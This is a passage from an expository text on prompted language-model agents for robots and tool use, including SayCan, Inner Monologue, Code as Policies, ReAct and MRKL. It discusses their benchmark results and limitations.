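Prompted models can now do some of the physical control that Huang and colleagues assumed. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, can look at camera images and send movement targets to a robot's low-level controller. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) collects results from several narrow simulated benchmarks on which Astra beat policies trained for robot control, including RoboLab-120, where it scored 74.8% against 51.0%. On three broader benchmarks, the best models scored only 17% to 23%. A better model made a large difference on RoboDojo, a test of robot manipulation, where Astra reached 22.5% and a model of the previous generation reached 0.9% through the same interface. In four studies that kept the model fixed, changes to parts of the scaffold, such as memory, interfaces and checking, also moved success rates by about 9 to 35 points.

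Results on physical robots vary widely by task. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded in 17 of 18 attempts to pick up and place rigid objects, but in none of 11 attempts to insert a plug. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, but that doesn't show how OpenAI had trained it beforehand. The same researchers also ran it in a simulated apartment where time kept passing while it computed its next action. It opened the fridge to put milk away, then carried fruit to a table and left the fridge door open for nearly eight minutes. In another run, it correctly decided to turn off the burner under an egg, but took so long that the egg charred.

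The main obstacle to completing a sensible plan used to be the wording of its steps, and is now their physical execution. In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested robots on open-ended household jobs such as preparing dinner and hosting guests. The best system, which combined Astra with a trained robot policy, scored 15.4 out of 100, while no trained policy scored more than 2.0 on its own. The planners often gave suitable instructions, but the robots made so many errors in carrying them out that they got stuck retrying a single task.

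## Choosing among trained skills: SayCan and the robots that followed

The household planner of January 2022 wrote its steps without any information about the home. Three months later, Ahn and colleagues released SayCan, which chose steps for a real robot in an office kitchen. The language model only ranked skills the robot already had, and a program weighted this ranking by each skill's estimated chance of success. The robot completed most requests. Two later projects from Google's robotics researchers gave the language model a larger role, one by telling it what had happened and the other by having it write programs.

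### Scoring the next step

When Google publicised SayCan in August, *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022) explained that robots could carry out only very short commands, such as picking up an apple. A language model can interpret a vaguer request, but its answer may be useless to the robot. If asked for help with a spilled drink, the model might suggest a vacuum cleaner when there isn't one in the room.

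SayCan avoids this by not letting the language model write freely. Every skill has a short description, such as "find a sponge". The prompt contains 17 example requests with numbered steps, followed by the new request, and the program computes how probable each description is as the next piece of text. It then chooses the skill k with the highest value of

p(d_k | i, h) × p(success | s, k).

Here d_k is the skill's description, i is the instruction, h is the list of steps chosen so far, and s is the current state of the robot and its surroundings. The language model supplies the first probability and the affordance function the second.

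Multiplying the two scores makes sense if a failed skill makes no progress and a successful one makes progress with the probability the language model gives. Both assumptions are rough. A failed grasp can set the task back by knocking over a can. The language model's score measures how likely a phrase is as text, so it depends on wording as well as usefulness. Ahn and colleagues found that a misspelling in a skill's name, or "a" where "an" belonged, could distort the scores.

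Suppose someone says "I spilled my drink, can you help?" and no sponge is in view. The probabilities below are invented, except the 0.10 for "done", which is the fixed value Ahn and colleagues used.

| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the sponge | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Find a coke can | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| Done | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.002 |

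The language model ranks "pick up the sponge" highest, but the robot cannot pick up a sponge that isn't there, so the program runs "find a sponge". It then adds that phrase to the prompt and scores every skill again. Now that the sponge is in front of the camera, the affordance of picking it up might rise to 0.80. If the language model gives that step 0.70, the product is 0.56 and the robot reaches for the sponge. The cycle repeats until "done" has the highest product. Given a similar request, Ahn and colleagues' robot found a sponge, picked it up, brought it to the user and stopped.

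Only some of the affordances came from a learned estimate of success. For picking things up, the program used a value function trained by reinforcement learning. For "find" and "go to", it used the distance to the target, because it already had every object's location. "Find a sponge" therefore meant driving to a known position, not searching. "Put down" always had an affordance of 1.0, on the assumption that the language model would rank it highly only after the robot had picked something up. Another rule stopped the robot from repeating a skill it had just completed.

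### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where they had also trained the skills, and in a real office kitchen. They used PaLM, a Google language model with 540 billion weights. Three people judged whether the chosen skills would fulfil each instruction and whether the robot fulfilled it. Each judgement needed two of the three to agree.

| Type of instruction | Number | Planned, mock | Executed, mock | Planned, real | Executed, real |
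|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill | 15 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Vague nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 47% | 60% | 40% |
| Vague verbs ("restock the chips") | 15 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 73% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Varied starting situations | 11 | 64% | 55% | 64% | 55% |
| Crowd-sourced wording | 15 | 87% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
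| All | 101 | 84% | 74% | 81% | 60% |

For most instruction types, a single instruction changes the score by about seven points, so small differences between rows mean little. Moving to the real kitchen barely affected planning but cut execution by 14 points. The language model chose from the same list of skills in both kitchens, but the robot had to carry out those skills outside the room where it had learned them.

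Most failures on long tasks happened because the robot stopped too early, for example after bringing one of two objects. These were large errors by the language model, because "done" always had an affordance of 0.1 and could beat a skill with an affordance of 1.0 only if the model gave it more than ten times the probability. The robot also had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple. It handled some of these requests correctly when Ahn and colleagues had the model write a short explanation before scoring the skills.

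The researchers attributed 65% of the planning errors to the language model and 35% to the affordance functions. Those shares exclude cases where the robot failed to carry out a good plan, which were clearest in the drawer test. The researchers added skills for opening, closing and using a drawer by listing their names, giving them affordances and putting a few examples in the prompt. SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but executed only 33% of them. The robot often failed to open the drawer wide enough or close it completely. The affordance function could not predict these failures because it was a simple rule that treated every drawer skill as possible whenever the robot stood beside the drawer.

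### Removing and replacing parts

The system completed few instructions without the language model. When Ahn and colleagues gave each full instruction directly to the policy behind the trained skills, the robot completed none of the 101. They also tried replacing each instruction with the known command, or sequence of commands, closest in meaning. This worked for 60% of the single-skill requests and none of the others, or 9% overall. The comparison shows that something had to break requests into steps. Because neither alternative was a serious planner, it does not show how well a conventional planning program would have done.

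Removing the affordances hurt performance less. The plan was right 67% of the time when the program took the skill the language model scored highest, and 74% of the time when the model wrote freely and a program matched each phrase to the nearest skill, much as in the household experiments. Compared with the 67% version, the affordances roughly halved the errors. Ahn and colleagues write in their introduction that the affordances nearly double performance, but their table doesn't support that.

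Affordances mattered most when the right plan depended on where the robot was and what it was holding. The full system planned 64% of those instructions correctly, compared with 18% and 36% for the two versions without affordances. A request to put a can on the counter needs fewer steps if the can is already in the gripper, and the language model had no other way to account for this.

Ahn and colleagues also replaced PaLM with FLAN, a model with 137 billion weights that had received extra training on instructions. Correct plans fell from 84% to 70% and successful executions from 74% to 61%, although the robot, skills and affordances were the same. This is good evidence that the language model contributed more than the ability to interpret commands. In the free-writing version, larger PaLM models planned better up to a point. The model with 8 billion weights planned 38% of the instructions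 correctly, compared with 72% for the one with 62 billion and 74% for the full model.

The examples in the prompt also made a large difference. In a text-only simulator with 50 instructions, the planning success rate rose from 10% with no examples to 64% with one and 88% with all 17. Much of the gain from the first example came from the model learning to end its plans. With no examples, it found the right steps about half the time but then usually failed to output "done".

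### Reporting what happened

SayCan adds a skill's name to the prompt whether or not the skill worked. If the sponge slips out of the gripper, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a step taken. The affordance function may respond to the new camera image, but the language model's ranking will be the same as if the robot were holding the sponge.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) changed this by writing the results into the prompt. After each skill, a vision model compared images from before and after, and the program added a note if the skill appeared to have failed. Another note could list the objects in view. If the robot went to fetch water and the note listed only tea, grapefruit soda and chips, the language model could now rank the soda higher. The prompt included examples of how to use these notes, such as trying again after a failed grasp.

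Across 120 trials in the kitchen, SayCan completed 30.8% of the tasks. Adding reports of success or failure raised this to 48.7%, and adding the lists of objects as well raised it to 60.4%. These rates are lower than in the original evaluation partly because people deliberately disrupted some trials to make skills fail. In those trials, SayCan succeeded 12.5% of the time on simple manipulation and never on the other two kinds of task. With both additions, the success rates ranged from 33% to 75% across the three kinds.

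In the kitchen, a person supplied the lists of objects. The researchers checked whether software could supply them instead, but the better of two vision models missed 28% of the objects in a small test. So about 18 points of the improvement came from an automatic system, and the other 12 needed a human observer.

The language model also responded to some reports that were unlike anything in its examples. In one demonstration, the researchers used a purple block that was too heavy for the robot arm to lift. When a person typed that it was too heavy, the model proposed finding a lighter one. Huang and colleagues caution that the model did this inconsistently, and that it sometimes ignored a report and chose a skill for an object that wasn't there.

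The reports matter for Kenton and colleagues' test, which a system passes if it would act differently when its actions had different effects. SayCan as a whole could pass in some cases because its affordances depend on the camera, but its language model was not told when an action failed. In Inner Monologue, the language model's own ranking could change after a failure.

### Writing a program for the robot

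A menu of named skills also limits what a robot can do. "Move the coke can a bit to the right" is easy to understand, but a SayCan-style robot can do it only if somebody has built a skill for moving things a bit to the right. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) instead had a language model write a short Python program. The prompt gave Codex commands written as comments, each followed by suitable code.

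The program can close the gripper around the coke can, read the gripper's position, add 0.1 to one coordinate, move there and let go. The language model doesn't need a skill for this movement, because it can do arithmetic on the numbers that other functions return. It can also write loops. When told to keep moving a red block to the right while it was left of a blue bowl, Codex wrote a program that checked both positions, moved the block 5 centimetres and checked again. The robot could then respond to changes on the table without another call to the language model.

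Codex could call a function that did not exist yet, because a program searched the new code for undefined functions and prompted the model again to write each one. Codex still needed the supplied functions to find objects, return their positions and, in the tabletop experiments, carry out the whole motion of picking up one object and placing it on another.

In a simulated test with coloured blocks and bowls, the method completed 80% of multi-step tasks of kinds not shown in its prompt. A language model that planned in ordinary English completed 64%, and a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations completed none. The trained policy had done well on familiar tasks, and slightly better than Codex on those that needed precise placement. The prompted model generalised much better than the trained policy, at least when the new task combined familiar operations. Liang and colleagues thought it would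 struggle to build a house from the blocks, because its prompt didn't show how to make complex structures.

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *CaP-X*, a later benchmark, that the early systems used functions people had tuned for the task, so it was unclear how much of the success came from the language model. They tested 12 models on the same seven simulated tasks with different sets of functions. Success rates rose steadily as each function handled more of the task. With only basic operations and a single attempt, no model matched programs written by experienced roboticists, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

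But the models recovered much of the lost performance when they could try again. With retries and a report on each attempt, Gemini 3 Pro did better using basic functions than it had using the convenient functions with one attempt. Written descriptions of what had changed in the scene helped most, while raw camera images led to worse results than error messages alone. With further additions, including a library of functions extracted from the models' own successful programs, Fu and colleagues matched or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. More computation and feedback could therefore replace some of what the human-designed functions had provided.

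The choice of model still matters a great deal. *CodeActionBench* (2026) tested nine coding-agent configurations through the same robot interface, without specialist software for recognising objects or planning grasps. Their success rates on 25 simulated tasks ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%.

### Whether choosing from a menu is a decision

Choosing from a fixed list can still be a decision, as when chess players choose among the moves that the rules allow. A list rules out a decision only if it leaves nothing to settle. People wrote SayCan's list of skills, and the language model only assigned numbers to them, but the list alone is a poor reason to deny that the model decided anything.

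SayCan's fixed list of skills still allowed many possible plans. A hypothetical list of 20 skills allows 20⁸, or about 26 billion, sequences of eight steps, nearly all of them useless for any given request. The examples in the prompt narrowed the choice considerably, because most of them involve finding an object, picking it up, taking it somewhere and putting it down. The language model still had to choose the object and destination and decide when to stop. None of the 17 examples mentions a spill, so the model must have learned in training to associate a spilled drink with a sponge.

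A better objection is that the language model did not make the final choice. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) uses SayCan to distinguish a language model from the larger system around it. The model suggests actions without regard to what is currently possible, a separate component rates their feasibility, and the system needs both to choose an action. In the invented spill example, the robot's first action was not the one the language model ranked highest.

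This is right, and it makes "the system decided" more accurate than "the model decided", but the two contributions were not equal. The affordance for putting things down was always 1.0, so the timing depended almost entirely on the language model. For picking things up, the affordance function could rule out a skill, but it had no information about what the user wanted, so on its own it would have favoured whatever the robot was best at. The language model supplied nearly all the connection between the user's goal and the robot's next step, which is the part of a decision people usually care about.

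Writing code lets the model make its choices earlier. Codex chose a rule in advance, and the rule then selected the movements. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) takes this further. A coding agent improves a program through trials on a real robot, with human guidance and simulation. The researchers then freeze the program. In the final tests, the program reads sensors and controls the robot without the coding agent or a person, so the language model has made all its decisions before the tests begin.

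A model can do better by choosing skills one at a time than by writing a whole program in advance. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 a fixed set of tools for five simulated tasks. The models succeeded 24% of the time when they wrote a complete program in advance, and 56% of the time when they chose a tool, looked at the result and chose again. The sample was small, with five attempts per model on each task, and one task that involved swapping blocks accounts for a good part of the difference. On the other four tasks, the rates were 27.5% and 47.5%.

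These menus were richer than SayCan's, because the models also chose where and how to apply each tool. Unlike SayCan's skills, most of the tools were written by another language model, Claude Fable 5.1, with people guiding some of the revisions. By 2026, a language model could do much of the work of writing a menu as well as choosing from it.

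## The loop of reasoning and acting: ReAct

SayCan's language model could only rank phrases that people had already written. In ReAct, which Yao and colleagues released in October 2022, the model writes its next action and can write out some reasoning first. A short program carries out the action, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The weights stay fixed, and each prompt contains one to six worked examples. ReAct beat agents trained for the task on two of four tests, but fell far behind the best trained systems on the other two.

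### Thoughts as actions

At step t, the system has a context

c_t = (o_1, a_1, …, o_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t).

Each o is an observation, such as the text that a search returned, and each a is an action. The policy is π(a_t | c_t), as in almost any acting system. Yao and colleagues changed the set of actions. If A is the original action space, for example three commands for reading Wikipedia, the enlarged one is

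Â = A ∪ L,

where L is the set of all possible text. They call a piece of text from L a thought.

An ordinary action is sent to something outside the model and returns an observation, so the context grows to (c_t, a_t, o_{t+1}). A thought â_t has no effect outside the model and returns no observation, so the context grows only to (c_t, â_t). The thought can still change what the system does next. For example, if the question is which of two magazines started first, writing "1844 < 1989" makes the right answer a more probable continuation.

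L is practically unlimited, so a system with no prior knowledge of language would struggle to learn which thoughts are useful. Yao and colleagues avoided this problem by showing examples to PaLM, the model with 540 billion weights behind SayCan. Some thoughts in the examples split a question into parts. Others extract a fact from a search result, supply common knowledge or suggest a new search after one fails. In question answering, a thought comes before every action. In longer tasks, the model writes thoughts only occasionally and chooses when to do so.

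### The program around the model

Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, published code for running the method on GPT-3. Its question-answering wrapper works roughly like this:

```
context = instructions + exemplars + question
for i = 1 to 7:
    context = context + "Thought i:"
    text = model(context), stopping before "Observation i:"
    context = context + text
    action = the part of text after "Action i:"
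    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
    context = context + "Observation i:" + run(action)
return a blank answer
```

Without the stopping rule in the fourth line, the model would probably make up search results, because an observation follows every action in the exemplars. The program cuts the text off after each action and inserts the real result as the observation. If the model writes a thought but no recognisable action, Yao's code calls it again and asks only for the action.

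The version for a household game is even simpler. Each line the model writes is either a game command or a thought, which begins with "think:". The program sends both to the game, but it replaces the game's reply to a thought with "OK." before prompting the model for the next line. The attempt ends after 49 lines if the task is unfinished.

Any skill at choosing search terms, recognizing useless results or working out answers has to come from the model and its prompt, because neither wrapper does these things. The wrapper does determine which actions the model can take. Yao and colleagues let it read Wikipedia but not edit it, and the purchases in their shopping test were not real.

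Adding a tool to such a wrapper takes little work. *A simple Python implementation of the ReAct pattern for LLMs*, by the programmer Simon Willison, includes a tool that searches Willison's blog. When asked whether Simon had been to Madagascar, the model listed both the blog and Wikipedia as places to look, then searched the blog.

### One question from start to finish

HotpotQA is a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages. Yao and colleagues gave the model only the question and three commands:

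- search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name. If there is no such page, it returns up to five similar titles.
- lookup[string] returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the "find" function in a browser.
- finish[answer] submits an answer and ends the attempt.

The trajectory below, with its wording shortened, uses all three. It is one of the six exemplars, so a person wrote the middle column. For a new question, the model writes that column.

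| Step | Written by the model | Inserted by the program |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | Instructions, exemplars and the question: whom did Matt Groening name the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after? |
| 1 | Thought: I need to search Milhouse and find the source of the name. Action: Search[Milhouse] | Observation: Milhouse is a recurring character in *The Simpsons*, created by Matt Groening. |
| 2 | Thought: The paragraph does not tell me, so maybe I can look up "named after". Action: Lookup[named after] | Observation: The name comes from President Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
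| 3 | Thought: So the answer is Richard Nixon. Action: Finish[Richard Nixon] | |

With these exemplars in its prompt, PaLM could do something similar on its own. One question was about an admiral who had collaborated with the author David Chanoff and served as ambassador to the United Kingdom. PaLM had to name the president he served under. It searched for Chanoff, then for William J. Crowe, and answered "Bill Clinton". The question did not include Crowe's name, so the model probably took it from the page about Chanoff.

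### Loops, chains and plans

People sometimes confuse loops with plans and chains, which can also use language models. In a plan, the model writes all the steps before any are carried out, as in the household experiments of January 2022. In a chain, a programmer fixes the sequence of calls. In a typical chain, the model might turn a question into a search query, the program would run the search, and the model would answer from the result. In a loop, the model chooses each action after reading the result of the previous one.

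| | Who chooses the steps | When | What ends the attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The model | Before the first action | The last planned step |
| Chain | The programmer | Before the program runs | The last programmed step |
| Loop | The model | After each observation | The model's finish command, or a limit set by the programmer |

Another exemplar shows why the difference matters. The task is to find the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. The opening of the page on the orogeny does not mention an eastern sector, but looking up the phrase reveals that the area is the High Plains. A search for "High Plains" brings up a page about two regions with that name, and a search for "High Plains (United States)" then gives the range as 1,800 to 7,000 feet.

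A model writing a plan in advance could not have named the High Plains unless it already knew the answer to the first half of the question. The typical chain would have stopped after one search, without finding the elevation. A programmer could add more searches to the chain, but other questions need fewer, and the programmer would still have to anticipate the ambiguous title. In the loop, the model decides how many searches to run and how to handle an ambiguous title.

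Inner Monologue used a loop of this kind before ReAct, and Yao and colleagues credit it as the first they knew of. Their main addition was to let the model write more freely between actions.

### Answering questions and checking claims

Yao and colleagues removed parts of the exemplars to find out what the thoughts and actions each contributed. One version had no thoughts and demonstrated only acting, a little like WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that had needed training to browse the web. Another left out the actions and observations, so it demonstrated only chain-of-thought reasoning. They ran all versions on HotpotQA and on Fever, a test in which a system decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not give enough information.

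| Method | HotpotQA, exact matches | Fever, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Reasoning only | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Reasoning only, majority of 21 attempts | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Acting only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best combination of ReAct and reasoning only | 35.1% | 64.6% |
| Best supervised system | 67.5% | 89.5% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct, which could consult Wikipedia, did no better than a model reasoning from memory. It scored two points lower, but that gap is too small to mean much. Yao's code page lists ReAct with PaLM at 29.4% on a random sample of 500 questions, which would remove the gap. On Fever, consulting Wikipedia helped. For example, one claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010. The reasoning-only version accepted it, while ReAct found the correct year, 2007, and rejected the claim.

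The supervised systems were more than twice as accurate on HotpotQA. Part of the reason may be the search tool, which Yao and colleagues made much weaker than the best available ones. They wanted to imitate how a person uses Wikipedia and to force the model to work out what to look for. A better tool would probably have raised the score, but the result would have been weaker evidence about the model because the model would have had less to do.

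Yao and colleagues then read 200 HotpotQA trajectories, 50 correct and 50 incorrect from both ReAct and reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for reasoning alone. This category includes a problem specific to ReAct, in which the model gets stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that always taking the most probable token caused this. That seems plausible, since repeated text in the context can make further repetition more probable.

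The model made a different reasoning error on a question that listed nine cast members of the musical *Hairspray* and asked for the middle name of an actress who had appeared with them. It started searching for the nine people one at a time, although it had only seven steps. Looking up the musical would have been more sensible.

Useless searches accounted for another 23% of ReAct's failures. The model often had trouble finding a better query after a search returned nothing informative. Most of the remaining failures, 29%, were correct answers that did not match the expected wording. Exact matching therefore understates ReAct's accuracy, though about the same share of failures with reasoning alone had this cause.

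Correct answers did not always reflect good research either. One question was which of two board games, San Marco or About Time, came out first. The model found a district of Venice called San Marco, failed to find a page called "About Time", and then wrote that *About Time* was a 2013 film, so San Marco must have come first. The answer was right, but no board game appears in the reasoning. About 6% of ReAct's correct answers rested on invented facts or reasoning, compared with 14% for reasoning alone.

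Since ReAct was better at getting facts and reasoning alone was better at structuring an argument, Yao and colleagues combined them. In one version, the program tried ReAct first and fell back on a majority vote among reasoning-only answers if ReAct ran out of steps. In the other, it took the vote first and turned to ReAct if no answer won at least half of the votes. These combinations needed only three to five reasoning-only answers to match a vote among 21. The program switched methods by a fixed rule that Yao and colleagues wrote, although they describe this as letting the model decide when to switch.

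### A household game

ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household. The system types commands such as "open fridge 1" to carry out tasks such as putting a clean knife on a countertop. A home can have more than 50 locations, which the system has to search for the necessary objects. Yao and colleagues wrote out three solved games for each of six types of task. Each prompt used two of the three in a particular order, which gives six possible prompts for each type of task. They tested the system on 134 new games.

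The best of six prompts succeeded in 71% of the games, the worst in 48%, and the average was 57%. The best of eight runs of BUTLER, an agent trained to imitate about 100,000 expert trajectories for each type of task, succeeded in 37%. The paper's headline claim of a 34-percentage-point lead compares the best prompt with the best BUTLER run. That comparison is fair, but someone who writes a single prompt should expect a success rate closer to 57%. Even the worst prompt beat BUTLER's best run by 11 points.

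The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. Yao and colleagues mention in a footnote that other researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,553 ALFWorld tasks and done much better than BUTLER. They left this system out of the comparison because it was trained on all six task types at once. The training setups do differ, but the omission means that ReAct's 34-point lead is over one imitation learner, not the best one available.

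When Yao and colleagues removed the thoughts from the same exemplars, the best prompt succeeded in only 45% of the games. Several published attempts at one game, the knife task, suggest why. Without thoughts, the model picked up a knife and tried to clean it before going to the sink. The game reported that nothing had happened, and the model went round the countertops repeating the same useless commands. With thoughts, the model picked up the knife, wrote that it now had to go to the sink, and completed the task. It was also a little lucky that the knife was in plain view, because it had passed three closed cabinets and three closed drawers without opening any of them.

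Both versions ran in a loop and received replies from the game. The version without thoughts kept repeating the same action despite clear, repeated signs that it had failed. A loop lets a system adapt when an action fails, as Kenton and colleagues' test for agency requires, but only if the model uses those replies.

The kind of thought also seemed to matter. Yao and colleagues wrote another set of prompts modelled on Inner Monologue, in which the thoughts mostly restated the current goal. The best of these scored 53%, 18 points below the best prompt with free-form thoughts, and the average was 48%, 9 points below the free-form average. In the knife game, this version repeatedly wrote that it needed a clean knife, took a dirty one and put it on the countertop unwashed. However, *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success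 to close similarity between the exemplars and the test tasks rather than to the thoughts.

### An online shop

WebShop is a simulated shopping site with 1.18 million real products. A customer might ask for a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140, and the system has to search, compare products, select options and buy. An attempt succeeds only if the product meets every requirement.

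| Method | Training or examples | Success rate on 500 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 1,012 human trajectories | 29.1% |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | The same, plus 10,587 training instructions | 28.7% |
| Acting only | One exemplar | 30.1% |
| ReAct | One exemplar | 40.0% |
| Human experts | | 59.6% |

When prompted to act without writing thoughts, a frozen model with one example of how to shop did about as well as a system trained on more than a thousand examples and then by reinforcement learning. For the dispute about whether prompting can produce agency without further training, this may be a more important result than ReAct's ten-point lead, which came from adding thoughts. The lead looks smaller on a more lenient measure, which gives partial credit when a product has only some of the requested features. On that measure, acting alone scored 62.3, ReAct 66.6 and the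 experts 82.1.

In one test, the customer wanted a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for less than $50. Without thoughts, the model bought the first search result, a strawberry banana product that cost $85. With thoughts, it noted what was wrong with each of three results, then opened the most promising page and found a product with an apple cinnamon option. In its next thought, it approved of the pack of 6, but it then clicked on the pack of 16 that the customer had asked for.

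The action was right even though the thought before it was wrong. This matters because Yao and colleagues present readable thoughts as an advantage of ReAct. They argue that people can inspect the thoughts to see why the system acted as it did, and edit them to correct it during a task. Editing can work because the thoughts are part of the context. But if a model's actions can differ from its written thoughts, the thoughts are an incomplete guide to its behaviour. CS288's *Agents Reasoning* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, still lists the faithfulness of written reasoning among the open questions about models trained to reason.

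### Smaller models and fine-tuning

According to Yao's code page, ReAct did better with GPT-3 than with PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4% against 70.9%) but worse on WebShop (35.8% against 40%). Using a much smaller model hurt ReAct's performance more. Yao and colleagues tested versions of PaLM with 8 billion and 62 billion weights on HotpotQA. At both sizes, ReAct did worse than the other three basic prompting methods, which were answering directly, reasoning alone and acting alone.

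ReAct prompting was competitive with a very large model but became a handicap with a smaller one. The ReAct paper suggests that smaller models had trouble learning both reasoning and acting from a few examples. Whatever the reason, the loop did not give a model the ability to use it.

Fine-tuning reversed the ranking. Yao and colleagues collected 3,000 trajectories in which ReAct had reached the correct answer, and trained the smaller models to reproduce the thoughts, actions and observations. They did the same for the other three methods, and ReAct was now the best of the four. After fine-tuning on ReAct trajectories, the model with 8 billion weights beat every prompting method on the one with 62 billion, and the model with 62 billion beat every prompting method on the one with 540 billion.

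Training on direct answers or on reasoning alone worked much worse. Yao and colleagues argue that this mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of which may be false, while training on actions teaches it how to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions.

These results support the idea that turning a pretrained model into an agent takes little work, though how little depends on the model's size. A few examples were enough for a very large model, but a smaller one needed further training before the loop was worth using. Even that training took fairly little work, because a prompted model had produced the 3,000 trajectories and the researchers only had to keep the ones with correct answers. The results also suggest that prompting had been a poor way to bring out what the models could do. Yao and colleagues thought that fine-tuning on more human-written examples might be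 a better way to get the most from ReAct.

### The loop in later models

In 2025 and 2026, developers were training models to reason and call tools, so prompts no longer had to teach the format by example. IBM explains that an agent can follow the ReAct pattern without the original style of prompting, although most such agents still use it or borrow from it. IBM also recommends limiting the number of rounds, as Yao's code does, to avoid endless loops. The cycle has changed little since LangChain and other libraries adopted it. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still uses the notation of contexts, thoughts and actions, and *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) describes the same sequence of thought, action and observation with a predefined set of tools. The biggest change is in how models learn to behave well inside the loop. Yao and colleagues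 suggested in 2022 that reinforcement learning could make ReAct stronger. Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Second Half* that reinforcement learning finally generalised, and that the recipe that worked for a wide range of tasks used language and reasoning.

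## Routers and wrapper libraries: from MRKL to LangChain

Yao and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each of their tests, with its own commands and worked examples. Programmers who wanted one system to search the web, do arithmetic and consult a company's database needed a more general design. A common one used a router to pick the right tool for each input. In May 2022 AI21 Labs described a router it had trained to do this. By November the programmer Harrison Chase had built one from a short prompt and a loop, and renamed it an agent.

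### The MRKL design

Karpas and colleagues at AI21 Labs started from the limitations of language models. A model had no access to information newer than its training data, such as the current weather or exchange rates, or to private data such as a company's client list. It was also unreliable at arithmetic. GPT-3 and AI21's own model, Jurassic-1, added two-digit numbers well but gave confident, nonsensical answers for four-digit ones. Fine-tuning could improve a model at one task, but the model would lose some of its versatility, and a company with many tasks would have to maintain many large models.

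Their design, MRKL (Modular Reasoning, Knowledge and Language, pronounced "miracle"), surrounds a general language model with modules called experts. An expert can be another neural network or an ordinary program, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database query.

The router picks an expert and, if that expert is an ordinary program, extracts the arguments, which are the exact values the program needs. Given the question "I had a dozen eggs and dropped one, so how many are left?", the calculator needs the numbers 12 and 1 and the operation of subtraction. If no expert suits the input, the router sends it to the general language model. An expert's output can be the final answer or go on to another expert.

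Adding an expert does not change the existing ones, so it cannot make them worse. Only the router needs retraining, which Karpas and colleagues considered a fairly light task.

### Training a router to use a calculator

Karpas and colleagues tested only whether their system, Jurassic-X, could extract the arguments for a calculator. They did not report how well their router chose among experts.

They used a version of Jurassic-1 with 7 billion weights and a method called prompt tuning. Unlike ordinary training, prompt tuning leaves the weights fixed. It puts a few extra tokens, in this case ten, in front of the text. Each token is a list of numbers that doesn't stand for a word, and training adjusts the numbers until the model tends to produce the right output.

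In the first experiment, the training set contained 40 pairs of one-digit numbers, in questions such as "How much is 5 plus 3?" Training ran for 3,000 steps of 32 questions, so each pair came up about 2,400 times. The researchers then tested the system on numbers with up to nine digits.

| Digits in each number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurassic-X with a calculator | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
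| GPT-3 alone | Not reported | 100% | 80.4% | 25.5% | 9.3% | Not reported |

This comparison shows why a calculator is useful, but it doesn't show that Jurassic-X's network was better at arithmetic. GPT-3 had to work out each sum, while Jurassic-X only had to copy two numbers and name an operation, which is not much harder with nine digits than with one.

The router often did much worse on kinds of questions its training had not covered. After training on numbers written as digits, it was right only 15.6% of the time on numbers written as words, but a router trained on words was right 98.7% of the time on digits. A router trained on addition got 97% of multiplication questions right but only 48% of division questions. After training on questions with a single operation, the router got about 1% right when the question asked for the sum of one number and the product of two others.

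So the router had not learned to read arithmetic questions in general. More varied training data fixed many of these failures, and Karpas and colleagues generated such data from templates with little effort. They wrote that the method still took work, though often a manageable amount. Developers had to train the router and test it thoroughly for each ordinary program it had to use.

They also tried skipping the training and putting ten worked examples in the prompt instead. All the results below are for addition.

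| Test | Ten examples in the prompt | Prompt tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-digit numbers, written as digits | 100% | 100% |
| Four-digit numbers, written as words | 62% | 95% |
| Nine-digit numbers, written as words | 0% | 98% |
| An unfamiliar wording, "The sum of x and y is" | 22% | 99.3% |

A plain prompt was therefore enough to achieve the most striking result, perfect accuracy on nine-digit sums. Tuning helped with the less regular ways people phrase questions, which matter a lot in a commercial product.

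The training was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, because there was no reward. The questions came from templates, so the right numbers and operation were available for each one, and training made that output more probable. The router was trained even though the language model inside it was frozen, so a system described as using a frozen model may still have trained parts around it.

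### Prompts in place of training

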